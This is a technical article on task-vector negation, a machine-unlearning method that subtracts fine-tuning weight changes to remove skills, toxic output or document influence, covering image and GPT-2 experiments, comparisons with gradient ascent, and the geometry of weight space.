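# Task-Vector Negation: Removing Knowledge from a Model by Subtracting Weights

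## What it means to subtract learned knowledge from a model's weights

Task-vector negation is a method for removing something a neural network has learned, such as a skill, a tendency in its output, a subject, or the traces of particular documents. An engineer trains a copy of the network on the unwanted material, records how that training changed the copy's weights, and then shifts the original network's weights in the opposite direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as one of several arithmetic operations on these recorded changes. Adding the changes from two tasks, for instance, produced a single model that could do both.

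A network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into an output through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A mid-sized language model has about seven billion of them. Training sets their values. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on an example, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training is a very long run on a large, mixed body of data, and fine-tuning is a much shorter run on narrower data, starting from the pre-trained weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training. Whatever the network learned from a given page is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else it does, so there is no separate entry to delete.

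### The ideal result and its price

Machine unlearning is the general name for attempts to remove learned knowledge from a model. Part of the demand for it comes from law, because the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, give the example of a language model that trained on bank records and can state a named customer's income. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence the model should keep.

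The ideal result is the retrained model, the network one would get by repeating the training without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define unlearning as bringing a model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model. Weights are a poor basis for this comparison. When Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, compared two independently retrained copies of an image classifier, the weight changes differed by a relative error of 0.72 to 0.73. The error was only slightly higher, at 0.75, for the classifier that had learned the forget set and undergone no unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, reserves the term "exact unlearning" for methods whose results match retraining in distribution. Negation doesn't guarantee this match, so it counts as approximate unlearning.

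Retraining a large model takes too much compute because the model has to be trained again on all the data that is kept. Removing one novel means retraining on everything else, and each new request means doing so again. Developers can't hold requests for long to handle them together. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, points out that the GDPR allows 30 days, so requests made more than 30 days apart need separate rounds of retraining. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) holds that the compute a practical method needs must grow with the size of the forget set, not with the size of the whole training collection.

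Researchers can still compare their results with a retrained model by working on a smaller problem. Lee and colleagues took a language model pre-trained before their news articles were published, then fine-tuned one copy on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone. The second copy serves as the retrained model and takes one fine-tuning run to produce. In such a benchmark, the model learns the forget set late in training, which probably makes it easier to remove than text from the middle of pre-training.

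### Training a model to forget

Most alternatives that take less compute than retraining are forms of optimisation-based unlearning, which trains the finished model further on a loss that falls as the model forgets. Four of these methods are repeatedly compared with negation.

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights so that the loss there rises.
- Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set.
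- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of bad answers and lowers their probability relative to the original model, with a loss that levels off as the probability falls.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, driving those for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector while holding those for retain-set text near their old values.

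The levelling-off in NPO addresses a defect of gradient ascent. The usual loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. This loss has a minimum of zero but no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it indefinitely, and a run that goes on too long wrecks the model. Ren and colleagues report a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

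### The recipe

Negation avoids the problem that the loss has no upper limit by training the model to lower the loss, as usual, and then reversing the resulting weight change. The basic method has four steps.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forget set with the usual loss, so that the copy gets better at the unwanted material. This step needs the forget set and nothing else.
2. Subtract the copy's starting weights from its final weights, number by number. The result is the task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_start, where θ stands for a full list of weights. This step needs no data.
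3. Subtract λτ from the weights of the model that is to forget, where λ, the scaling coefficient, is a single number that sets the strength of the edit. This needs no data either, but the two models must share one architecture so that their weights line up.
4. Try several values of λ and keep the best, judging by validation data that played no part in the fine-tuning.

Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53. Its entry in τ is then 0.03. Subtracting λ times this entry from the original weight gives 0.47 with λ = 1 and 0.485 with λ = 0.5. Every other weight changes by the same rule, using its own entry in τ.

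The forget set for a skill or a tendency need not come from the original training data. Ilharco and colleagues made the language model GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting a vector derived from a public collection of toxic comments, and any good sample of toxic text would have worked. Liu and colleagues say more generally that a forget set for a generative model can include examples that were never in the training data. The retain set is optional, which is useful when nobody can say what it should contain for a whole language model.

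λ must be chosen carefully. A larger λ usually makes the model forget more, but it also does more collateral damage, meaning loss of performance on anything other than the forget set. Ilharco and colleagues measured this damage with a control task, which is a task outside the target. For their image models, they used ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects. They tried 21 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and kept the largest at which the model retained at least 95% of its original accuracy on the control task. This rule limits the damage on the control task but does not guarantee any particular amount of forgetting.

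That is close to selectivity, which is how much a method forgets for a given amount of collateral damage. A score for preservation alone can't measure this. Liu and colleagues define one such score, locality, as the share of retain-set examples on which the edited model still gives the original model's output, so an unedited model scores a perfect 1. A rule like the 95% threshold also protects only what the control task measures. The outcome is sensitive to λ, and according to *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning up finished unlearning vectors, the outcome with a single vector also depends on the fine-tuning configuration and the choice of candidate vector.

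Fine-tuning takes most of the compute needed to make the vector, and it takes longer with a larger forget set. The subtraction is one pass over the weights, and each trial value of λ requires one evaluation. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs no slower. Tang and colleagues timed the methods on an image classifier with 100 classes. Negation took 4 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, gradient ascent with a retain-set term took 23, and two methods that retrain on false labels took about 110. These ratios depend on how many passes over the data each competing method makes, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

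There is also a theoretical argument for fine-tuning a copy of the model and subtracting what it learned, rather than using gradient ascent. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges, unlike gradient ascent, and takes this as a sign that it is less prone to forgetting too much. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a well-behaved fine-tuning run guarantees only a well-behaved copy. Subtraction produces a different model, whose weights no training run reached.

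### Three operations under one name

The recipe doesn't specify which model the copy starts from. That starting model, called the reference checkpoint here, can be different from the model being edited. Papers that report results for "task vectors" have used three different choices of reference checkpoint.

Ilharco and colleagues edited a pre-trained model with a vector measured from that same model:

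θ_new = θ_pre − λ(θ_ft − θ_pre)

Nobody had deliberately taught the image models the unwanted skill of recognising traffic signs, but they could already do it to some degree after pre-training. Fine-tuning identified the direction in weight space that strengthened this skill. Ren and colleagues give this formula in their survey, and *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* likewise measures the vector from the model it edits. *CATA* (2026), which handles successive deletion requests, keeps the pre-trained model as the fixed reference for all of them.

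Lee and colleagues began with a model that had already learned the forget set, and trained it on that set further:

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_reinforced − θ_full)

Here θ_full is the model fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together, and θ_reinforced is the same model after ten more passes through the forget set, enough to overfit it. The formula has no coefficient, which amounts to λ = 1. It is the 2022 formula with different symbols, but θ_full has already learned this exact text, so the extra training captures only what was left to learn. The method therefore relies on the assumption that this remainder points the same way as the original learning did.

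The third choice is a checkpoint from before the forget set entered training:

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_fgt − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the early checkpoint and θ_fgt is that checkpoint after fine-tuning on the forget set alone. Rezaei and colleagues use this formula, as do Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The formula is an approximation of unknown quality because learning isn't additive, as Tang and colleagues say of joint fine-tuning. If it were, θ_full would equal θ_0 plus a forget-set change plus a retain-set change, and subtracting the forget-set change at λ = 1 would leave exactly the retrained model. The formula also requires the early checkpoint. Developers normally keep theirs, and the makers of some open model families, including OLMo and Pythia, publish them. Rezaei and colleagues offer an optional term that adds back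 a vector from a retain-set sample of the same size as the forget set.

Papers use the name "task vector" inconsistently. Rezaei and colleagues present the early checkpoint as a departure from task vectors and report much better forgetting with it. Cai and colleagues treat the same arithmetic as the plain task-vector baseline that their own method improves on, and mention only in passing that Lee and colleagues measured from θ_full. *From Facts to Personas* (2026), a study of removing role-play characters from language models, uses a baseline with one set of low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices) trained on all 15 characters and another trained on the two unwanted ones. The paper calls this "the original formulation", although the 2022 experiments had no jointly trained model to subtract from. A row labelled "task vector" in a results table can therefore mean any of the three, and two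 such rows may not be comparable.

### Four things one might want removed

Success depends on the target. If the target is a task, such as reading text in photographs, success means low accuracy on that task with performance on the control task intact. For a behaviour, success means that the model does it less often. A language model that has stopped producing insults may still be able to recognise them, which is fine for most purposes. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, lists toxic and biased text as the behaviours people have targeted with negation.

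To remove a topic, an edit should leave the model unable to supply the knowledge however it is asked. To remove the influence of particular documents, an edit should make the model match one retrained without them, which may still know a good deal about the topic from other sources. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the forget set contains the Harry Potter novels and the retain set contains pages from a fan wiki, so a model trained only on the wiki can still answer some questions about the plot. An edited model that can't answer any questions about Harry Potter has therefore lost more than the influence of the novels. It may also reveal what its developers removed. Membership inference attacks use a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data, and an abnormally high loss is as revealing as an abnormally low one.

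RESTOR, a benchmark that Rezaei and colleagues use, tests whether unlearning restores the correct knowledge a model had before. Its forget set consists of documents with false statements about well-known people and things, and training on them overwrites that knowledge. A model that stops answering questions on the subject earns no credit, though that would satisfy anyone who wanted the topic gone.

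Tang and colleagues tested the difference between removing a concept and removing individual examples, using a subtraction method that computes its vector without fine-tuning. They first tried to remove half of the training images in each of five classes of tree and keep the other half. Accuracy fell equally on both halves, because the method removes what the images have in common and both halves share the same features. Methods that train on false labels preserved the half meant to be kept but removed too little of the other. When the images to be forgotten were chosen at random, subtraction did almost nothing, and the false-label methods left those images easier to identify than retraining did. A membership inference attack was right 84 to 88% of the time after the false-label methods, compared with 63 to 68% for the retrained model. None of the methods reproduced the results of retraining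 in either test.

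## The first experiments: image tasks and toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on image classifiers and text generators. For images, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, and its training brought the lists for matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each candidate class and picks the closest match. It can therefore be used for tasks it wasn't trained for, often with middling accuracy. The experiments aimed to remove that accuracy.

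### Eight image tasks

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP for each of eight tasks, using 2,000 steps with 128 images per step. They kept the representations of the class names fixed, so each task vector includes only the weights that process images. They did this for three sizes of CLIP, and the table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest, ViT-L/14.

| Task | What the model has to name | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned copy | After negation |
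|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Make, model and year of a car | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 |
| DTD | Textures | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.3 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.5 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.7 |
| RESISC45 | Scenes in aerial and satellite images | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 |
| SUN397 | Scenes and places | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 |
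| SVHN | Digits in photographs of house numbers | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Larger models had higher average accuracy on the eight tasks before negation and lower accuracy after it. The average fell from 48.3% to 24.0% for ViT-B/32, the smallest model, and from 55.2% to 21.3% for ViT-B/16.

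The small loss on ImageNet is partly a result of the 95% rule for choosing λ, under which the largest model's control score was unlikely to end below 71.7%. The experiment showed how far scores on the target tasks could fall within that limit.

The effect of negation depends on the task vector's direction, not just its length. Any large enough change to the weights will lower accuracy, so Ilharco and colleagues also applied a random vector, scaled layer by layer to the length of the task vector. On ViT-L/14, this lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, exactly as much as negation did, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. Raising λ for the random vector lowered both scores together, and no value gave a model that was good at ImageNet and bad at the target.

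The other baseline was gradient ascent, which used the same training settings but flipped the sign of the loss. It reduced accuracy on the target tasks more than negation did, to 3.9%, but it also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. The two smaller models fell below 1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and were no longer usable.

On MNIST the edited model scored 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. A model can score that far below chance only if its answers still depend on which digit is in the picture, so the edit had partly inverted the skill. This may not matter to someone who only wants the model to stop performing the task. But a model that had never learned digits would score near 10%, so the edit overshot by the standard of the retrained model.

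ImageNet is also only one control task. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) repeated negation on the same eight tasks and found much more damage on a second control task.

### Where negation removed less

Negation worked worst on SUN397, where the largest model kept 50.8% accuracy, and second worst on Cars. Both datasets resemble parts of ImageNet, which also includes churches and minivans, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected that this overlap was the cause. An edit that makes a model worse at scenes would also lower its ImageNet score, so the 95% rule would limit how far the edit could go. To test this, they removed the overlapping classes from ImageNet (everything under "wheeled vehicle" for Cars, and everything under "structure" or "geological formation" for SUN397) and measured again. The result for Cars did not change, and accuracy on SUN397 fell only to 48.1%, so the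 overlap explains very little of the resistance.

Their other explanation is that negation removes less when fine-tuning adds less. Across tasks, the more accuracy a copy gained in fine-tuning, the more the model tended to lose when they subtracted the vector. If training hardly improves the copy, the vector doesn't clearly point toward higher accuracy, so subtracting it doesn't clearly lower accuracy. SUN397 fits this explanation, since fine-tuning the largest model added only 14 points there. The correlation is loose, though. Accuracy on MNIST rose 23 points in fine-tuning and fell 74 under negation, while accuracy on GTSRB rose 49 and fell 44.

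They state a resulting limitation, which is that the more strongly a model already shows a behaviour, the harder it is to remove by negation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove text that a model has memorised, and it applies directly to the variant that Lee and colleagues tested.

Two more tasks in the appendix gave similar results. The first was reading text in pictures, or optical character recognition (OCR). The training images were photographs of scenes with the name of a wrong class written on them, and the copy learned to classify each image by the written word instead of the scene. Subtracting the resulting vector greatly reduced reading accuracy and changed ImageNet accuracy little, especially in the larger models. The second task was naming people, using nearly a million pictures of about a thousand celebrities. Accuracy fell again, but less than for OCR. Ilharco and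 colleagues suggest that the small gain from fine-tuning is again the cause.

None of these image experiments tried to remove a particular fact or document. Naming celebrities comes closest, because the model must link each face to a name, and it is one of the cases where negation did less well. This evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to expect that negation would succeed at removing facts.

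### Toxic comments and GPT-2

The text experiment dealt with a behaviour, producing toxic text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. They used only comments that scored above 0.8 and made five passes through them.

To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", to make toxic output more likely. The control was perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A value of 16 means the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options. They kept the largest λ at which perplexity stayed within 0.5 of the original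 model's. The results for GPT-2 Large were as follows.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negation | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

The comparison with training on non-toxic comments is the most useful, since most engineers would try training a model on good examples first. This training removed less toxicity than negation and raised perplexity more. Gradient ascent reduced the share of toxic outputs to zero, but only because the model could no longer write. Detoxify still gave that model's output an average toxicity score of 0.45, while the output of the medium-sized GPT-2, also ruined by gradient ascent, got 0.00, so the classifier's scores mean little when the text is incoherent.

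Negation worked better in larger models, as it had with the images. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small it fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, and a random vector lowered it to 3.2%. Each percentage comes from 1,000 texts, so the drop in GPT-2 Small was from 37 toxic texts to 25, which could easily be due to chance. The drop in GPT-2 Large, from 48 to 8, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

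A harder test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for studying toxic output. Ilharco and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each opening and recorded the most toxic one. GPT-2 Large's toxicity again fell a good deal with little change in perplexity, but much of it remained on the 1,200 most provocative openings.

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a weak control for a language model because it checks fluency, and a model could lose some ability to reason without becoming much worse at predicting encyclopaedia prose. GPT-2 had little reasoning ability to lose, but later models have more. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) used reasoning and general-knowledge tests as controls for Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, and found that subtracting a plain toxicity vector did not reduce toxicity effectively without lowering scores on those tests.

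### Why negation stays closer to the original model than gradient ascent

The contrast with gradient ascent seems odd at first because both methods use the gradient of the same loss on the same data, and both move the weights towards a higher loss. After a single training step, the two methods are the same.

Write g for the gradient of the forget-set loss at the pre-trained weights, and η for the step size of the training. One ordinary step moves the copy to θ_pre − ηg, so the task vector is

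τ = −ηg

and negation gives

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ = θ_pre + ληg

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) state in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* that τ = −ηg after one pass over the data with plain gradient descent, when the gradient is computed on all the data at once. Subtracting λτ from the original weights therefore gives exactly the same result as one step of gradient ascent with step size λη. The 2022 experiments used an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so their task vectors are not simple multiples of the gradient. At λ = 1, subtracting the first step still matches one ascent step with the same optimiser, apart from a small term that shrinks the weights, because flipping the sign of the loss also flips the rescaled step.

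Results about one gradient ascent step therefore also apply to subtracting a task vector built from one fine-tuning step on the same data. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single ascent step unlearns one training example in linear models and small two-layer networks.

The methods part at the second step, because each now computes its gradient in a different place. The copy has moved downhill and the ascending model uphill. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. With λ = 1, and ignoring smaller terms, two steps give

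negation: θ_pre + 2ηg − η²Hg

ascent: θ_pre + 2ηg + η²Hg

The gap between them is 2η²Hg. If the loss surface curves upwards along this direction, the gradient at the second step is weaker for the copy and stronger for the ascending model. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for sums of task vectors, with an error of order η² that depends on the curvature. Their formula reduces to this gap for one task, two steps and a coefficient of −1.

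Over many steps the gap becomes very large. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient for the weights of the correct answer has size (1 − p) times the length of the input x, where p is the probability the classifier gives that answer. As the copy learns, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks toward zero, whereas under ascent p approaches 0 and the gradient grows toward its maximum, the length of x, and stays near it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced NPO, to explain why ascent keeps changing the weights in response to examples the model has already forgotten.

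A model with one weight w illustrates the difference. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is p = 1/(1 + e^−w), w starts at 0, where p is one half, and the step size is 1. After 100 ordinary steps, w is about 4.6 and p is 0.99. Negation with λ = 1 then puts w at −4.6 and p at 0.01, which is low enough to count as forgetting. After 100 steps of ascent from the same start, w is near −99 and p is about 10^−43. Ten times as many steps would move the ascending weight ten times as far, but would add only about 2.3 to the weight of the copy trained with ordinary steps.

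Fine-tuning doesn't always limit the length of τ. In this example the copy's weights never stop changing, but they change so slowly after a while that τ stays short for any practical length of training. When the loss has a minimum at some finite setting of the weights, the copy can settle there, and τ then stops growing.

Proofs of the difference exist for logistic regression, the many-weight version of this example. Zhang and colleagues show that ascent moves the weights a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the examples are few compared with the weights and nearly unrelated to each other. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* proves that the fine-tuning half of negation converges. By contrast, it proves that, under a similar condition, the size of the ascent gradient never drops below a positive constant, so each step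 worsens the loss by at least a fixed amount.

### Whether gradient ascent had a fair chance

The derivation suggests that gradient ascent fails mainly because it moves the weights too far. Ilharco and colleagues give direct evidence for this in their appendix. They took the image models that ascent had ruined and moved the weights part of the way back towards the original ones in a straight line, which amounts to giving ascent its own scaling coefficient. The resulting models had better trade-offs between the target tasks and ImageNet than the negated models did. Ilharco and colleagues recommend this scaled-back ascent when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly.

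This considerably weakens the headline comparison. Negation used a λ tuned to protect ImageNet accuracy, while ascent ran to the end without a similar adjustment. With that adjustment, ascent did better than negation on the image tasks. The 2022 results still show that negation works without first training a model until it breaks, but they don't show that it is more selective than well-tuned ascent.

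The length of the ascent run also matters a great deal. When Park and Cho ran it on larger CLIP-type models with the same eight tasks, their standard amount of training lowered target accuracy from 56.4% to 7.7% and left ImageNet accuracy at 55.7%. A longer run lowered target accuracy only a little further, to 4.1%, but reduced ImageNet accuracy to 28.1%. Stopping early can limit this damage, but the right moment is hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues used ascent to make a language model forget the biographies of two of 200 invented authors, the best result came at the sixth step and then deteriorated quickly. They found no pattern that would predict the best stopping point. With negation, an engineer can finish the fine-tuning and try different strengths afterwards.

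The ascent baseline also had no retain term, which gradient difference adds. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* that negation had none either, so the comparison was even in this respect. But people who use ascent in practice usually add a retain term, and the 2022 paper does not show how negation would compare with that combination.

Adding a retain term probably wouldn't have saved an ascent run of that length. In a small synthetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues, performance on the retain set collapsed under ascent with or without a retain term. Huang and colleagues trained language models on a retain loss plus a weighted forget loss, and flipped the sign of the forget loss to compare ascent with descent. At every forget-loss weight they tried, the ascent version moved further from the original model and lost more general ability. This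 supports training the copy by descent, but it doesn't show what happens when one subtracts the result.

### The directions of task vectors

For negation to spare other tasks, one task's vector should not point in the same direction as another's. Ilharco and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs of image tasks had similarities close to 0. The highest values were among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which all involve reading digits, and between the two sets of satellite images.

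The one-step identity shows why the angle matters. If the vector for task B is −η times the gradient of B's loss, then subtracting λ times the vector for task A changes B's loss by about

(λ/η) τ_A · τ_B

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. At right angles this sum is zero, and B is unharmed to a first approximation. If the vectors point partly the same way, B's loss rises. Removing handwritten digits should therefore do some harm to the reading of house numbers. The 2022 paper does mention the reverse effect, that adding the MNIST vector sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN, but its tables for negation give only the target task and ImageNet.

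Near-orthogonality between task vectors is unsurprising, because two random directions in a space with a hundred million dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.0001. Even a small similarity is therefore a sign of shared structure. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* reports significant correlation between the vectors of different tasks in the two smaller CLIP models and proposes a training penalty to reduce it.

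That 2026 paper treats the overlap as a source of interference between tasks. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves a limit on how much subtracting one task's vector can raise the loss on another. The limit is proportional to C(3/2 + ε), where ε is the largest cosine between any two of the vectors and C is small when fine-tuning has moved the weights only a little. Going from right angles (ε = 0) to no restriction on the angle (ε = 1) raises the limit by only two thirds, so in this proof most of the protection comes from the vectors being short. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) instead proposes an explanation based on the model's outputs. It relies on a property called weight disentanglement, which means that moving along one task's vector changes the outputs only for that task's inputs.

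Task vectors also approach their final direction early in fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that the vector turned quickly towards its final direction. When they added the intermediate vectors for two image tasks, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that gradients over the first five passes through the data kept a cosine above 0.8 with the gradient of the first pass. A finished task vector therefore probably still points in roughly the same direction as the one-step vector, which would make negation behave much like a single long ascent step of limited size. These results also suggest that a short fine-tuning run might be enough for negation, though both papers tested shorter runs only for addition.

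Ilharco and colleagues advise caution with larger learning rates, the step sizes used in fine-tuning, because raising the rate reduced accuracy faster in the models they built by adding vectors than in the individual fine-tuned models. They didn't run this test for negation either, but *NegMerge* (2024) later found that the results of negation are also highly sensitive to the fine-tuning settings.

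## Straight lines between models and what lies beyond them

Whatever λ an engineer chooses for a given task vector, the edited model lies on one straight line,

θ(s) = θ_pre + sτ

with the pre-trained model at s = 0, the fine-tuned copy at s = 1 and the negated model at s = −λ. A network's loss is a very irregular function of its weights, so it isn't obvious that a straight line should pass through working models at all. The usual explanation is a property called linear mode connectivity.

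### Linear mode connectivity

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this into a measurement. They trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights and then tested models along the line between the two results. Only chance factors separated the copies, such as the order of the training data and the random alterations to it, as *Model Merging* (2026) describes the test. The error barrier between models θ_1 and θ_2 is

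B = max E((1 − α)θ_1 + αθ_2) − ½[E(θ_1) + E(θ_2)], with α from 0 to 1

where E is the share of examples that a model gets wrong. Frankle and colleagues counted two models as connected if the barrier was below 2%, which allows for noise. The barrier usually peaks at the midpoint, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

Two copies of a model are much more likely to be connected if they share the early part of training. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) summarizes the finding that copies end up in the same connected region if they train together for the first few passes through the data and then separate. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model share all of pre-training, so they should be connected too, and in practice they usually are. For example, Park and Cho built CLIP-type models by combining one half of the pre-trained weights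 with one quarter each of two copies fine-tuned on different tasks. These mixtures gained about 20 points of accuracy on both tasks and lost no accuracy on ImageNet.

Some theoretical accounts of task arithmetic assume a stronger property than connectivity, called cross-task linearity, in which a model halfway between two fine-tuned models has internal features roughly halfway between theirs. Like connectivity, this property describes the points between models.

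### The far side of the pre-trained model

Negation uses negative values of s, which lie on the opposite side of the pre-trained model from the fine-tuned one. This is extrapolation, so a low barrier between the two models does not limit the loss there. Suppose the loss on a control task is (s − ½)². The pre-trained and fine-tuned models both have a loss of 0.25, and every model between them has a lower loss, so there is no barrier. But at s = −1 the loss is 2.25, nine times the pre-trained model's loss.

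So negation needs two further conditions. The first is that outputs on the target task keep changing roughly linearly for some distance past the pre-trained model:

f(x; θ_pre − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) − λ τ · ∇f(x)

Here f is the model's output for input x, and ∇f(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights, evaluated at the pre-trained weights. If fine-tuning raised the score of the right answer by 3, subtracting the vector at λ = 1 should then lower that score by about 3.

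Forgetting can also follow from a weaker assumption. Write L(s) for the target loss along the line and suppose it is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight chord between two of its points. The pre-trained model lies between the negated model and the fine-tuned one, so

L(−λ) ≥ L(0) + λ[L(0) − L(1)]

If the loss is convex along the line through the original and fine-tuned models, negation must raise the target loss by at least λ times the amount that fine-tuning lowered it. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which negation tended to remove more when fine-tuning had added more. A convex loss also has no barrier between the two models, so convexity would explain both connectivity and forgetting.

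The second condition is that control tasks are nearly flat in the direction of −τ, and here the bowl shape works against the engineer. To second order, the control loss after negation is

L_c(−λ) ≈ L_c(0) − λ τ · g_c + ½λ² τᵀH_cτ

where g_c is the gradient of the control loss and H_c its matrix of second derivatives. The middle term vanishes if τ is at right angles to g_c. The last term has nothing to do with that angle. If it is positive, it harms the control task in both directions along the line, and doubling λ makes it four times as large.

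### How far one can go

Park and Cho measured both kinds of damage with the eight image tasks from 2022 and four large CLIP-type models. They fine-tuned more lightly than in the original experiments, changing only part of each attention layer through small low-rank adapters. They fixed the values of λ in advance instead of tuning them for each task. As a second control, they tested on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday classes.

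The table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, over the 32 combinations of model and task. Before the edits, accuracy averaged 58.3% on the target tasks, 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 71.5% on ImageNet. The last six rows are for a different edit that Park and Cho propose, which changes only the model's last layer.

| Edit | λ | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
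| Subtracting the task vector | 0.5 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 1 | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 1.5 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 2.9 |
| Last-layer edit, same model as source | 0.5 | 24.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Last-layer edit, same model as source | 1 | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Last-layer edit, same model as source | 1.5 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Last-layer edit, another model as source | 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
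| Last-layer edit, another model as source | 1 | 32.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Last-layer edit, another model as source | 1.5 | 38.9 | 11.0 | 16.3 |

Subtraction at λ = 1 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.50% to 69.95% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.95% to 63.51%. On average, these models kept 98% of their ImageNet accuracy, which would have met the 95% rule from 2022, but only 83% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy. At λ = 1.5 they would still have met the rule, keeping 96% of their ImageNet accuracy and 71% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy.

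Most of the forgetting happened as λ rose from 0 to 0.5, when the target task score fell by 22 points and the CIFAR-100 score by 4. From 0.5 to 1, the target score fell by another 8 points and the CIFAR-100 score by another 9, so judged by CIFAR-100, subtraction had stopped being selective before λ reached 1.

Park and Cho also tested the fine-tuned copies themselves, which lie at s = 1 on the same line. Fine-tuning had lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.1 points on average and ImageNet accuracy by 0.3. CIFAR-100 accuracy therefore falls in both directions, which curvature can explain but a simple slope can't, because a slope would raise accuracy in one direction. A parabola through the CIFAR-100 results at s = −1, 0 and 1 predicts a drop of 4.1 points at λ = 0.5, where the measured drop was 4.2, and 27.9 points at λ = 1.5, where it was only 22.7. In this fit, curvature accounts for about three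 quarters of the drop at λ = 1. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives drops of 0.5 and 3.0 points at λ = 0.5 and 1.5, close to the measured 0.6 and 2.9. The fit is rough because it uses average accuracies and not the loss of a single model, but it suggests that finding vectors at right angles to each other would not remove most of the harm to CIFAR-100.

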